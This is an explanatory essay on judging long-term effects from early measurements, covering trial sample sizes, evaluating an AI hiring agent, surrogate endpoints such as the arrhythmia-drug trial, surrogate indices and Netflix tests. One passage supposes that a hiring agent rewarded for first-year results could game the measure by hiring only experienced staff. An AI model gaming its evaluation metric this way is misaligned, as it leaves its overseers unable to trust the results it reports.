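A randomised trial can avoid confounding and still miss a real effect, because two groups will differ somewhat by luck. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. There is a handy rule for how many people this takes:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

The rule comes from how much the gap between the two groups' averages varies by chance. With n people in each group, the standard error of that gap is √(2/n), measured in SDs of the outcome. The true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected. Setting the effect size equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives just under 16 divided by the effect size squared.

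| Effect size | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 64 | 128 |
| 0.2 SD | 400 | 800 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,400 | 12,800 |

If an agent's hires score 0.2 SD higher than the old recruiters' hires, that is a worthwhile improvement. But a company that fills 100 posts a year, and has the agent fill a randomly chosen half of them, would need eight years of hiring to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

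The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so an effect that fades to a quarter of its original size takes sixteen times as many people to detect. If a school programme raises test scores by 0.2 SD in its first year and by 0.05 SD five years later, a trial with 400 children in each group can usually detect the first effect but will probably miss the second. The evaluators then couldn't tell whether the benefit had vanished or had become too small for the trial to detect.

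Later events make it harder to tell what an action caused. Between a reading lesson at seven and a wage at thirty, people move house, fall ill, marry and lose jobs. Random assignment spreads these events evenly between the groups on average, so they don't bias the result, but they make wages vary more. If the lesson raises wages by the same amount but their spread doubles, the effect size halves and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it.

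People also drop out of studies. If evaluators lose touch with a fifth of participants at random, they need to start with 25% more. The sample has to grow even more when people stay in the study but stop the treatment. If a quarter of the women in a drug trial stop taking their pills and get no benefit from then on, the average effect shrinks by about a quarter, and the trial needs nearly 80% more women. When people leave because of how things are going for them, the results are biased, and adding participants doesn't fix that.

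Results from one trial can disrupt another that is still running. The Estonian hormone trial had recruited 1,823 women, and its researchers expected to finish treating them before the American results came out. But the American results were published early, half a year after Estonian recruitment ended, and greatly affected the trial. *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)* recounts that in Britain, the Medical Research Council reviewed the new evidence and closed a third trial that October.

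It is harder still to tell whether women who start hormones younger do better, because this requires comparing two effects. A trial just large enough to detect a drug's overall effect would need four times as many people to detect an equally large difference between the drug's effects in the younger and older halves of its participants. Researchers who divide the participants in an ordinary-sized trial into enough groups will also find some differences by chance.

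Technology companies can run experiments on very large numbers of users. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* uses two experiments on the Chinese app WeChat, each with more than a million users. With 500,000 users per group, the rule gives a smallest detectable effect of less than 0.006 SD. But companies usually run such tests for days or weeks, even when they intend to keep the change for a year or more. A longer test ties up users the company wants for other experiments and delays the next version of the product. So companies tend to decide from early measurements, and adding more users to a short test doesn't show how they will behave months later.

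### Judging one agent by its yearly results

A trial with hundreds of people per group doesn't help a company that has one agent and gets one set of results a year. Suppose the agent is worth £1 million a year more to the company than its old recruiters would have been. Luck makes this difference vary from year to year with a standard deviation of £2 million, twice the agent's true advantage. Suppose also that somebody can estimate what the recruiters would have achieved each year, which is a generous assumption.

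Over several years the advantage adds up faster than the luck does, because good and bad years partly cancel out. After N years the expected total advantage is £N million, while the standard deviation of the luck is £2 million × √N. After two years the expected advantage is £2 million and the standard deviation is £2.8 million, so a better agent will still look worse than the recruiters about a quarter of the time.

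A common standard of evidence requires a result to be at least two standard errors from zero. The expected result meets this standard after 16 years, when the advantage is £16 million and the standard deviation of the luck is £8 million. Even then, the company has only about an even chance of detecting the advantage, because the actual total is as likely to be below £16 million as above it. The company needs about 31 years to have an 80% chance, and it will have replaced the agent many times by then.

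An AI agent is easier to judge than a chief executive in one way, because many companies can run identical copies of it. If the copies' luck is independent, 16 of them produce as much evidence in one year as a single copy produces in 16 years. But copies in the same economy share some of their luck. A recession or a new employment law affects all of them at once, and averaging over more copies doesn't remove that shared effect.

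Suppose a quarter of the yearly variance comes from shocks that affect every copy. With k copies, it then takes 16 × (0.25 + 0.75/k) years for the expected result to be two standard errors from zero.

| Copies | Years if luck is independent | Years if copies share a quarter of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 16 | 1 | 4.75 |
| 100 | under 1 | 4.1 |
| No limit | under 1 | 4 |

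The first few copies shorten the wait a lot, but no number of copies brings it below about four years. The table's figures start from when results begin to arrive, so they exclude the consequence delay. If it takes three years to tell whether a hire was good, the company has to add three years to each figure.

A good comparison group removes some of the common shocks. If researchers randomly assign some companies to use the agent and others to keep their recruiters, a recession hits both groups, and subtracting one group's results from the other's removes much of its effect. The comparison doesn't remove shocks that affect the agent's choices in particular. If every copy of the agent prefers candidates who want to work from home, a year in which customers start demanding meetings in person will hurt all the copies' hires at once and leave the recruiters' hires mostly unharmed. Human recruiters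 make more varied mistakes, so their bad years are less likely to coincide.

### Running the agent again

An overseer can also rerun an AI agent from an earlier moment, which is impossible with a person. If the overseer has saved the agent's full state at that moment, including its memory and instructions, they can load it, change one sentence of the instructions, and keep everything else the same. They can also run a hundred copies side by side.

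This solves Holland's problem for questions about the agent's behaviour. If the agent rejected a candidate, the overseer can change the name on the application, rerun the decision many times, and see whether the name made a difference. Rerunning the agent also solves the problem when everything that matters is inside the computer. An overseer can restore both a code repository and the agent to an earlier state, let the agent try a different fix, and run the same tests on both versions.

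A fixed task gives some of the same benefit even when people are involved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) asked every participant to make the same model-training program run faster, and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR could give everyone an identical copy of the program and measure how fast it ran, but it couldn't reset the people, so it still had to compare different people.

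The overseer can reload the hiring agent and rerun its decision, but can't restore the labour market of two years ago. The candidates the agent turned down have since taken other jobs, and the people it hired have trained colleagues, annoyed customers or left. The overseer can learn that the agent would have hired someone else in 40 of 100 reruns, but not how that other person would have performed. A simulated company could only forecast this, and the forecast would only be as good as its builders' knowledge of how hires turn out.

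Reruns can still make the records more useful. An AI doctor choosing between two drugs might, for some patients, choose differently when rerun on the same notes. If it picks each drug about half the time for these patients, the drug each of them actually got was close to a coin toss. Comparing the patients who got each drug would then work much like a randomised trial, though nobody planned one. But it would need as many patients as any other trial, and if the drugs are meant to prevent strokes, the overseer would still have to wait years to count the strokes.

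## Why can an early sign of success point the wrong way?

A doctor can measure blood pressure within weeks instead of waiting years to count strokes. Evaluators use surrogates like this mainly to save time. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a group of breast cancer patients in which a fifth had died after about 13 years, but a fifth had either relapsed or died after only about six. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore finish in about half the time.

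Sometimes evaluators can't measure the final outcome. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) explains that European trials of yellow fever vaccines can't usefully count infections because the virus doesn't circulate in Europe, so researchers may measure antibodies instead.

A surrogate can get a good treatment to patients sooner. American regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. They approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) reports that later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and that the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

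Patients who took aducanumab didn't get the benefit that its effect on the surrogate had suggested. In the surrogate paradox, an action makes the outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes.

### The Prentice criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the final outcome. In practice this mostly comes down to one condition: once you know the surrogate, the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome, the condition is

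P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

For blood pressure to be a valid surrogate for stroke, patients with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of stroke whether or not they take the drug. If those on the drug have more strokes at the same blood pressure, the drug probably affects stroke risk in a way that blood pressure doesn't capture. Blood pressure must also predict stroke, since otherwise a change in blood pressure would be no reason to expect a change in stroke risk. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) uses a more recent version of the condition, which compares only patients who also started out alike, for example in age.

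A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Prentice thought that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, retention after one month might be a reasonable surrogate when a company compares two interview guides. It would be a bad one for judging a bonus paid at the end of the first month, because the bonus would keep people until they received it without making anyone a better hire.

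The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice considered breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of deaths. They would have to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without an advanced cancer hardly ever died of the disease, but narrowly enough that women with one faced the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

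### Correlation is not enough

People who propose a surrogate can usually show only that patients who do well on it also tend to do well later. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, give the example of cancer patients whose tumours shrink after treatment. These patients live longer, but perhaps only because stronger patients are more likely both to respond and to survive. Fleming and Powers warn that correlation with the later outcome is not enough to make a measure a surrogate.

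In trials of drugs given before breast cancer surgery, an early sign of success predicted how individual patients would do but was almost useless for working out which treatment was better. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 of these trials, with 11,955 patients. Some patients had a complete response, meaning that the samples taken in surgery contained no remaining cancer. These patients had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest. But when the analysts compared whole trials, a treatment's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these later events.

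The 3% estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 12 trials, and its confidence interval runs from 0% to 25%. The trials also compared very different treatments. Even so, 25% would be low for a measurement that predicts individual patients' results so well.

Buyse and colleagues think the most important explanation for such gaps may be that doctors react to the surrogate. If cancer remains after the first drug, they may treat the patient more aggressively after surgery. More patients on the worse drug then get this extra treatment, so survival can even out between the two groups. The same could happen in a company where managers give extra training to new staff who struggle in their first month.

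### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and expecting them to save lives seemed reasonable. According to Fleming and Powers, more than a quarter of a million Americans a year took encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs, after a heart attack.

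The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this worked. Its 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The patients had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Before assigning patients to groups, doctors openly tried up to three drugs on each one, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By March 1989 they had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

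Encainide and flecainide had already succeeded on the surrogate in every patient who entered the comparison. In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving both drugs because too many patients on them were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), counted the deaths over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
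|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The final report concluded that nobody knew how the drugs had caused these deaths.

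The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and non-fatal arrhythmias, so someone monitoring the patients for these milder harms would have had no reason to stop the drugs.

Earlier experience hadn't revealed the scale of the danger either. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) reports that drug companies' records on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide contained no indication of such a serious effect. The case report *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* gives a slightly different history, in which safety data from the early 1980s had linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, especially in people with heart disease, and this led to the trial. Either way, it took a placebo group to show that the drugs were killing people, because when a heart attack survivor dies suddenly, the death looks like a result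 of the disease being treated.

If the quarter of a million Americans had all faced the same added risk as the patients in the trial, the drugs would have caused about 12,000 extra deaths in ten months. This is only a rough estimate, because patients outside the trial may have differed from those in it. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by applying the trial's result to people with other heart conditions without direct evidence. The researchers kept testing moricizine but eventually stopped that trial too, because more patients were dying on the drug.

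### How better heartbeats can mean more deaths

An invented example shows how the arithmetic of the paradox works. Suppose 10% of patients with arrhythmia die within a year, compared with 4% of patients without it. Without treatment, 20% of patients are free of arrhythmia. The overall death rate is then

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.8%

A drug raises the share of patients who are free of arrhythmia to 80%. If arrhythmia were all that mattered, the death rate would fall to

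0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%

But the drug also kills another 5% of patients, regardless of whether it stops their arrhythmia. The death rate is therefore 10.2%, higher than with no treatment.

The drug's total effect is its benefit through the surrogate plus its effects by other routes. In this example, the drug raises the arrhythmia-free share by 60 percentage points, and multiplying that by the 6-point difference in risk gives a benefit of 3.6 points. If the drug does more than 3.6 points of harm by other routes, it is worse than no treatment. Measuring heartbeats more accurately wouldn't help, because the harm doesn't appear in them.

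The drug also fails the Prentice criterion. Among patients free of arrhythmia, 9% of those on the drug die, compared with 4% of those not taking it. But researchers could learn this only by counting deaths. By the usual standard, a trial with about a dozen patients per group would be enough to show that the drug improves heartbeats, and it would look like a clear success, but showing that the drug raises deaths from 8.8% to 10.2% would take about 7,000 patients per group.

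### Ways a surrogate can mislead

The drug in the example causes harm through a path that bypasses the surrogate, and such paths are common in medicine. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, but *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) points out that it can also cause fatal bleeding. The combined hormone pill in the Women's Health Initiative is another example. Hormone therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol tend to have less heart disease, but the women who took the pill had more heart disease.

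A surrogate can also mislead when something else causes both it and the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Fleming and Powers explain that the amount of virus in the mother's blood affects both her CD4 count and the baby's risk. A drug that boosted CD4 cells late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would improve the surrogate but leave the baby's risk unchanged.

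In the invented heart drug example, suppose now that arrhythmia is harmless, and that frail patients are more likely both to have it and to die. Of every 100 patients, 80 have arrhythmia, and the drug's only effect is to stop it in 60 of those 80, chosen at random. The death rate stays at 8.8%, though the surrogate predicts 5.2%. The arrhythmia-free group now includes many frail patients, so its death rate rises from 4% to 8.5%. Someone who compared arrhythmia-free patients with and without the drug might conclude that the drug was dangerous, although it had no effect on deaths.

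*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that even when a treatment works entirely through the surrogate, the statistical condition can fail if the surrogate and the outcome share a hidden cause. Randomly assigning the treatment doesn't remove this problem, because whether a patient has arrhythmia isn't assigned at random.

Sometimes the surrogate captures only part of what makes a treatment work. In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, one vaccine did better than a second on two leading antibody measures but cut cases by only 58%, while the second cut them by 85%. Anyone who chose between them on those two measures would have picked the less effective vaccine. Fleming and Powers think the second vaccine probably worked better because it also triggered immune responses to other parts of the bacterium.

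The treatment may also change the surrogate mainly in people who don't benefit from the change. Suppose half of a school's pupils are weak readers. Each extra book raises a weak reader's later exam score by 4 points, but lowers a strong reader's by 1 point because it takes time from other subjects. An extra book therefore adds 1.5 points on average. The school starts a reading programme that gets the strong readers to read two more books each but has no effect on the weak readers. The average pupil reads one more book, so the school expects the average score to rise by 1.5 points, but it falls by 1 point.

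Finally, a surrogate can measure how well people perform now when the goal is to improve what they can do later. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or without AI. The students then took an exam without AI.

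Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. But on the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version largely avoided this harm, but their advantage on the practice problems didn't carry over to the exam.

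Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. Practice scores are normally a fair sign of learning because students have to do the work to get them, but the chatbot let them get the scores without it. The exam came soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how much the students would know years later. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, but a chatbot that made fewer mistakes would probably raise practice scores further without giving students more reason to think.

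A company's hiring agent could do something similar by filling every vacancy with experienced people and taking on no trainees. The first year's results would look excellent, but the company would run short of senior staff several years later. This could happen without anyone gaming the measure, although an agent rewarded for first-year results would have a reason to game it.

### Conditions that rule out the paradox

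*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur under each of the main definitions of a good surrogate. One of these definitions requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The reading programme meets that requirement, since it changes exam scores only by changing how many books pupils read, but it still lowers the scores.

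Statisticians have since found conditions that rule out the paradox. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) uses a common set of three. Suppose higher numbers are better for both the surrogate and the outcome. Let μ₁(s) be the average outcome of treated people whose surrogate equals s, and μ₀(s) the same average for untreated people.

1. Within each group, people with a higher surrogate do at least as well on average, so μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) never fall as s rises.
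2. Treatment shifts the surrogate upwards across its whole range, so that for any value s, at least as many treated as untreated people score above it.
3. Among people with the same surrogate value, treated people do at least as well on average as untreated people, so μ₁(s) ≥ μ₀(s).

The proof is short. Write S₁ for the surrogate with treatment and S₀ for the surrogate without it, and E for the average over everyone. Then

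E[μ₁(S₁)] ≥ E[μ₀(S₁)] ≥ E[μ₀(S₀)]

The left-hand side is the average outcome with treatment, and the right-hand side is the average without it. The first step follows from condition 3. The second follows from conditions 1 and 2, because moving people to higher surrogate values can't lower the average outcome if the outcome never falls as the surrogate rises.

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proved a related result that allows for hidden common causes. Its conditions have to hold separately among people who are alike on those causes, so that frail patients are compared with other frail patients. Evaluators can't check these conditions if they don't know which patients are frail.

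Even a treatment that is guaranteed to help on average can harm individuals. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and a better surrogate harms nobody. The Prentice criterion holds, and the treatment raises the share of people with a good outcome by 3 percentage points. Yet 23.5% of people have a bad outcome because of the treatment. The average still improves because the treatment helps slightly more people than it harms.

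### Why the conditions are hard to check in time

Evaluators who have only the surrogate can check condition 2, but not conditions 1 and 3, which involve the final outcome. Condition 3 is the most troublesome because it assumes that the treatment does no net harm beyond what the surrogate captures, and such harm is usually what evaluators are worried about. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test using observed data alone, but those data must include the outcome.

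A failed condition doesn't prove harm either. The harmless heart drug changes nobody's chance of dying, but it fails condition 3 because patients without arrhythmia die more often on it than off it. Evaluators who insisted on all three conditions would therefore reject some good treatments.

VanderWeele also proposed three questions, summarised in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, that people can ask without outcome data. Might the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate? If the answer to all three is "probably not", evaluators can be more confident in the surrogate. But the answers depend on how well people understand the treatment. Before the arrhythmia trial, many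 cardiologists would presumably have answered "probably not" to the first question.

The usual alternative is to rely on an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Researchers can test the conditions in that study. But to apply the result to a new study that has measured only the surrogate, they have to assume that the surrogate and the outcome are still related in the same way, which Hsiao and colleagues consider unlikely.

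There is evidence that the relationship between an early sign and the final outcome can change. In ten older trials in advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46%. To explain the fall, Buyse and colleagues point to the growing number of treatments that patients could receive after their disease had got worse.

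Hsiao and colleagues propose measuring how much the relationship found in Study A can change before the conclusion about the treatment changes. Their method generates many altered versions of that relationship and uses each to predict the treatment's effect in Study B. Evaluators can be fairly comfortable relying on the surrogate if only drastic changes make the treatment look harmful, but they should worry if small changes are enough. Someone still has to decide how large a change is plausible, and Study B contains no outcomes that could help them.

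Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, take a more cautious approach to a related problem. A trial can't show how the same person would have fared under the other treatment, so many different patterns of individual effects fit the same data. They look for a way to use the surrogate that holds up under the worst of the patterns they consider. When the data allow the surrogate and the outcome to move in opposite directions, their method gives the surrogate less weight, possibly none. This makes its predictions safer but less informative. To apply the predictions to a new population, researchers must also assume that people with the same starting characteristics would respond in the same way there.

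Liu and colleagues demonstrated their method on kidney disease, using the change in kidney function over 18 months to stand in for the change over two years. Both measure the same thing, with endpoints only six months apart, and the researchers had several completed trials to learn from. A company that puts an AI agent in charge of hiring for the first time has no comparable earlier study to draw on.

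## How well do early measurements predict later results?

Other evaluators do have earlier studies, and some have used them to check early predictions against final outcomes. In most of these checks, the early measurements correctly predicted the direction of an effect, but often not its size. There is less evidence for longer delays.

### The surrogate index

When one surrogate captures only part of what matters, evaluators can measure several and combine them into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the final outcome. They then estimate an action's long-run effect as its effect on the index. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out this method.

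Suppose a government runs a randomised trial to find out whether a new teaching programme will help more pupils finish secondary school. The trial records which pupils took the programme and every pupil's maths and reading scores a year later, but the pupils won't reach graduation age for another eight years. So the government also needs data on older pupils who never took the programme, including their scores at the same age and whether they graduated.

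The calculation then takes three steps.

1. Use the older pupils' records to work out how strongly each score predicts graduation. Suppose an extra SD in maths goes with a graduation rate 6 percentage points higher, among pupils with the same reading score. An extra SD in reading goes with 4 points, among pupils with the same maths score.
2. Use the trial to estimate what the programme did to each score. Suppose it raised maths by 0.2 SD and reading by 0.1 SD.
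3. Multiply each effect by its weight and add the results.

predicted effect = (6 × 0.2) + (4 × 0.1) = 1.6 percentage points

With more early measurements, the sum becomes γ₁τ₁ + γ₂τ₂ + γ₃τ₃ + …, where each τ is the action's effect on one measurement and each γ is that measurement's weight.

The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold, which Athey and colleagues call unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability. Unconfoundedness means that nothing but the programme explains the difference in scores between the trial's two groups, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy is the Prentice criterion applied to all the early measurements together, so pupils with the same two scores must be equally likely to graduate whether or not they took the programme. Comparability means that the same scores imply the same chance of graduating in both datasets. It could fail if the older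 pupils grew up in a recession, when staying at school was more attractive than looking for work.

Using several measurements makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of judging an advert by clicks. Clicks may have predicted purchases well for past adverts, but a clickbait advert gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. If the advertiser also measures the time people spend on the seller's website, it will probably predict purchases more accurately.

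The prediction will still be wrong if something important remains unmeasured. Suppose persistence also affects graduation, with each extra standard deviation (SD) raising the graduation rate by 5 percentage points, and that it is unrelated to test scores among the older pupils. If the programme raises persistence by 0.2 SD, the true effect is 2.6 points instead of the predicted 1.6. But if the programme drills pupils so hard for the tests that persistence falls by 0.4 SD, the graduation rate drops by 0.4 points, even though the government predicted a rise of 1.6.

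An unmeasured skill can also distort the weights. Suppose instead that persistent pupils tend to be better at maths, and that half of the 6 points really come from their persistence. A programme that improves maths without making anyone more persistent would then raise graduation by (3 × 0.2) + (4 × 0.1) = 1.0 point.

*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a similar error caused by later investments. For example, schools might put pupils with good early scores into advanced classes, which also help them graduate. In the older pupils' records, the benefit of the classes would look like an effect of the scores, so the index would overestimate the effect of a new programme whose pupils don't get those classes.

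Athey and colleagues worked out how wrong the index can be if surrogacy fails but the datasets are comparable. If the programme changes the chance of graduating by at most c points among pupils with the same scores, the true effect lies within c points of the prediction. If c is 2 points and the prediction is 1.6, the true effect could be anywhere from −0.4 to 3.6 points. The government has to choose c by judgement, because it can't test surrogacy or comparability until the trial's pupils reach graduation age.

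### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in Riverside placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a comparison group. Researchers followed both groups for nine years, or 36 quarters. Over that time, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

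Athey and colleagues then set aside the long-term results from Riverside. Using data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, they estimated how well employment, earnings and welfare payments in the early quarters predicted employment over the full nine years. They applied the resulting weights to Riverside's early results and compared the prediction with the actual long-term result. They also tried a naive prediction, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

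| Quarters of early data | Naive prediction (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the naive prediction was nearly double the true effect, because the programme's benefit was large at first and then shrank. The index was off by only 0.3 points, seven and a half years before the final data were available. It also predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the true gain of $249.

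The index also had standard errors 35% smaller than those of the nine-year result. It can be more precise because people lose jobs over nine years for many reasons unrelated to the programme. Those events add noise to the real outcome, but the index leaves out whatever the early measurements don't predict.

This result is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks. The outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, so the six early quarters made up a sixth of what they were used to predict. An evaluator at the time also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough, since the index was still a third too low after three.

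The comparability assumption also failed when Athey and colleagues checked it against the full data. Over the nine years, the employment rate in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same early record. This biased the estimated effect only slightly, probably because a gap that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when evaluators subtract one group's result from the other's. Without assuming comparability, an evaluator with six quarters of data could have said only that the effect was between −7.6 and 19.4 percentage points, compared with −18.6 to 12.4 without assuming surrogacy.

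Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. If six quarters of data turn out to be enough to predict the long-term results of many job-training programmes, evaluators can be more confident about the next one. This approach works for kinds of action that people repeat often and follow for years.

### Nine trials in poorer countries

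In their working paper *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test on nine randomised trials in development economics, including cash grants in Uganda, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy for mothers in Pakistan. The final outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each trial, they learned the weights from the comparison group, predicted the long-run effects from earlier surveys, and compared the predictions with the measured effects.

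The predictions were too low by about 0.05 SD on average. The average true effect was only 0.105 SD, so the index captured little more than half of it. A funder who relied on the index would have rejected some programmes that were worth paying for.

Bernard and colleagues think one reason is that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. If deworming raises later income partly through social skills that nobody measured, the index leaves out that part of the benefit. They also point to the prediction models, which pull everyone's predicted outcome towards the average. But any good model does that when it has little information, and this alone wouldn't bias the estimated effect if surrogacy held. Missing measurements therefore seem the better explanation.

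Using more of the available measurements hardly helped. The average error was −0.059 SD with the single best early measurement and −0.049 SD with a regression on all of them. The index also wasn't clearly more accurate where it was better at predicting individuals' outcomes. The early measurement in the breast cancer trials had the same weakness.

As in California, the predictions were more precise than the real long-run results, with standard errors about half as large (52%). Whether this makes up for the bias depends on the size of the trial. For the version of the index that Bernard and colleagues studied most closely, the typical error was 0.102 SD even after removing sampling noise. If s is the standard error of the long-run result, the index is more accurate on average when

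0.102² + (0.52s)² < s²

This holds when the standard error, s, is above about 0.12 SD. In a simple trial with n people per group, s is √(2/n), so the trial would need fewer than about 140 people per group. In a larger trial, evaluators who can wait will usually get a better answer from the real outcomes, so the index's main advantage is speed.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That may be fair for a funder averaging over many programmes, but it's risky when judging a single programme. The errors varied by about 0.09 SD around their average of −0.05 SD. If they followed a bell curve, nearly 30% of predictions would be too high.

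Early measurements may also predict later results less well than these nine trials suggest. Bernard and colleagues point out that researchers usually pay for a long follow-up when the early results were good and seemed likely to last, and such effects are easier to predict. Predictions further into the future had slightly larger errors, but this trend could be due to chance.

### When some outcomes have already arrived

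Evaluators often have final outcomes for some people, as the company does for its agent's earliest hires. The company can use these outcomes to correct its predictions, with a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = known effect + λ × (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect for those with known outcomes)

The "known effect" comes only from people whose outcomes are already known. The term in brackets uses predictions to adjust for how those people happen to differ from the whole group. If the predictions are biased, the bias appears on both sides of the minus sign and cancels out. The weight λ is larger when the predictions are good.

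*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* compares this method with the surrogate index. In an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A check that looks for disagreement between the two methods detected a problem in just 11% of runs, though it did detect the problem on a dataset of 14 million users. So a company's dataset can be large enough to produce a confident but wrong estimate and still be too small for the check to detect the error.

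Prediction-powered inference avoids most of this error, but it needs enough people whose outcomes are known, and those people must resemble the rest. If the hiring agent's methods or the job market changed halfway through, the early hires would be a poor guide to the later ones.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Technology companies can check early judgements far more often than governments can. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 variants in total. They predicted each variant's 63-day effect from the first 14 days of data, then compared the conclusion with the one Netflix would have reached by waiting the full 63 days.

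Conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with those based on 63 days about 95% of the time. If Netflix launched every variant with a statistically significant benefit, 79% of the variants it launched using the 14-day data would also have qualified at 63 days (the precision). But it would have launched only 65% of the variants that qualified at 63 days (the recall).

It may seem odd that a method can be right 95% of the time and still miss a third of the good variants. The reason is that most variants aren't worth launching, and agreeing about those is easy. These invented numbers for 1,000 variants roughly match Netflix's percentages:

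| | Worth launching at 63 days | Not worth launching at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch after 14 days** | 65 | 17 |
| **Don't launch after 14 days** | 35 | 883 |

The early and late decisions agree on 65 + 883 = 948 variants, or about 95%. But a manager who never launched anything would agree with the late decision on 900 variants. So agreement is a poor measure of judgement when good options are rare.

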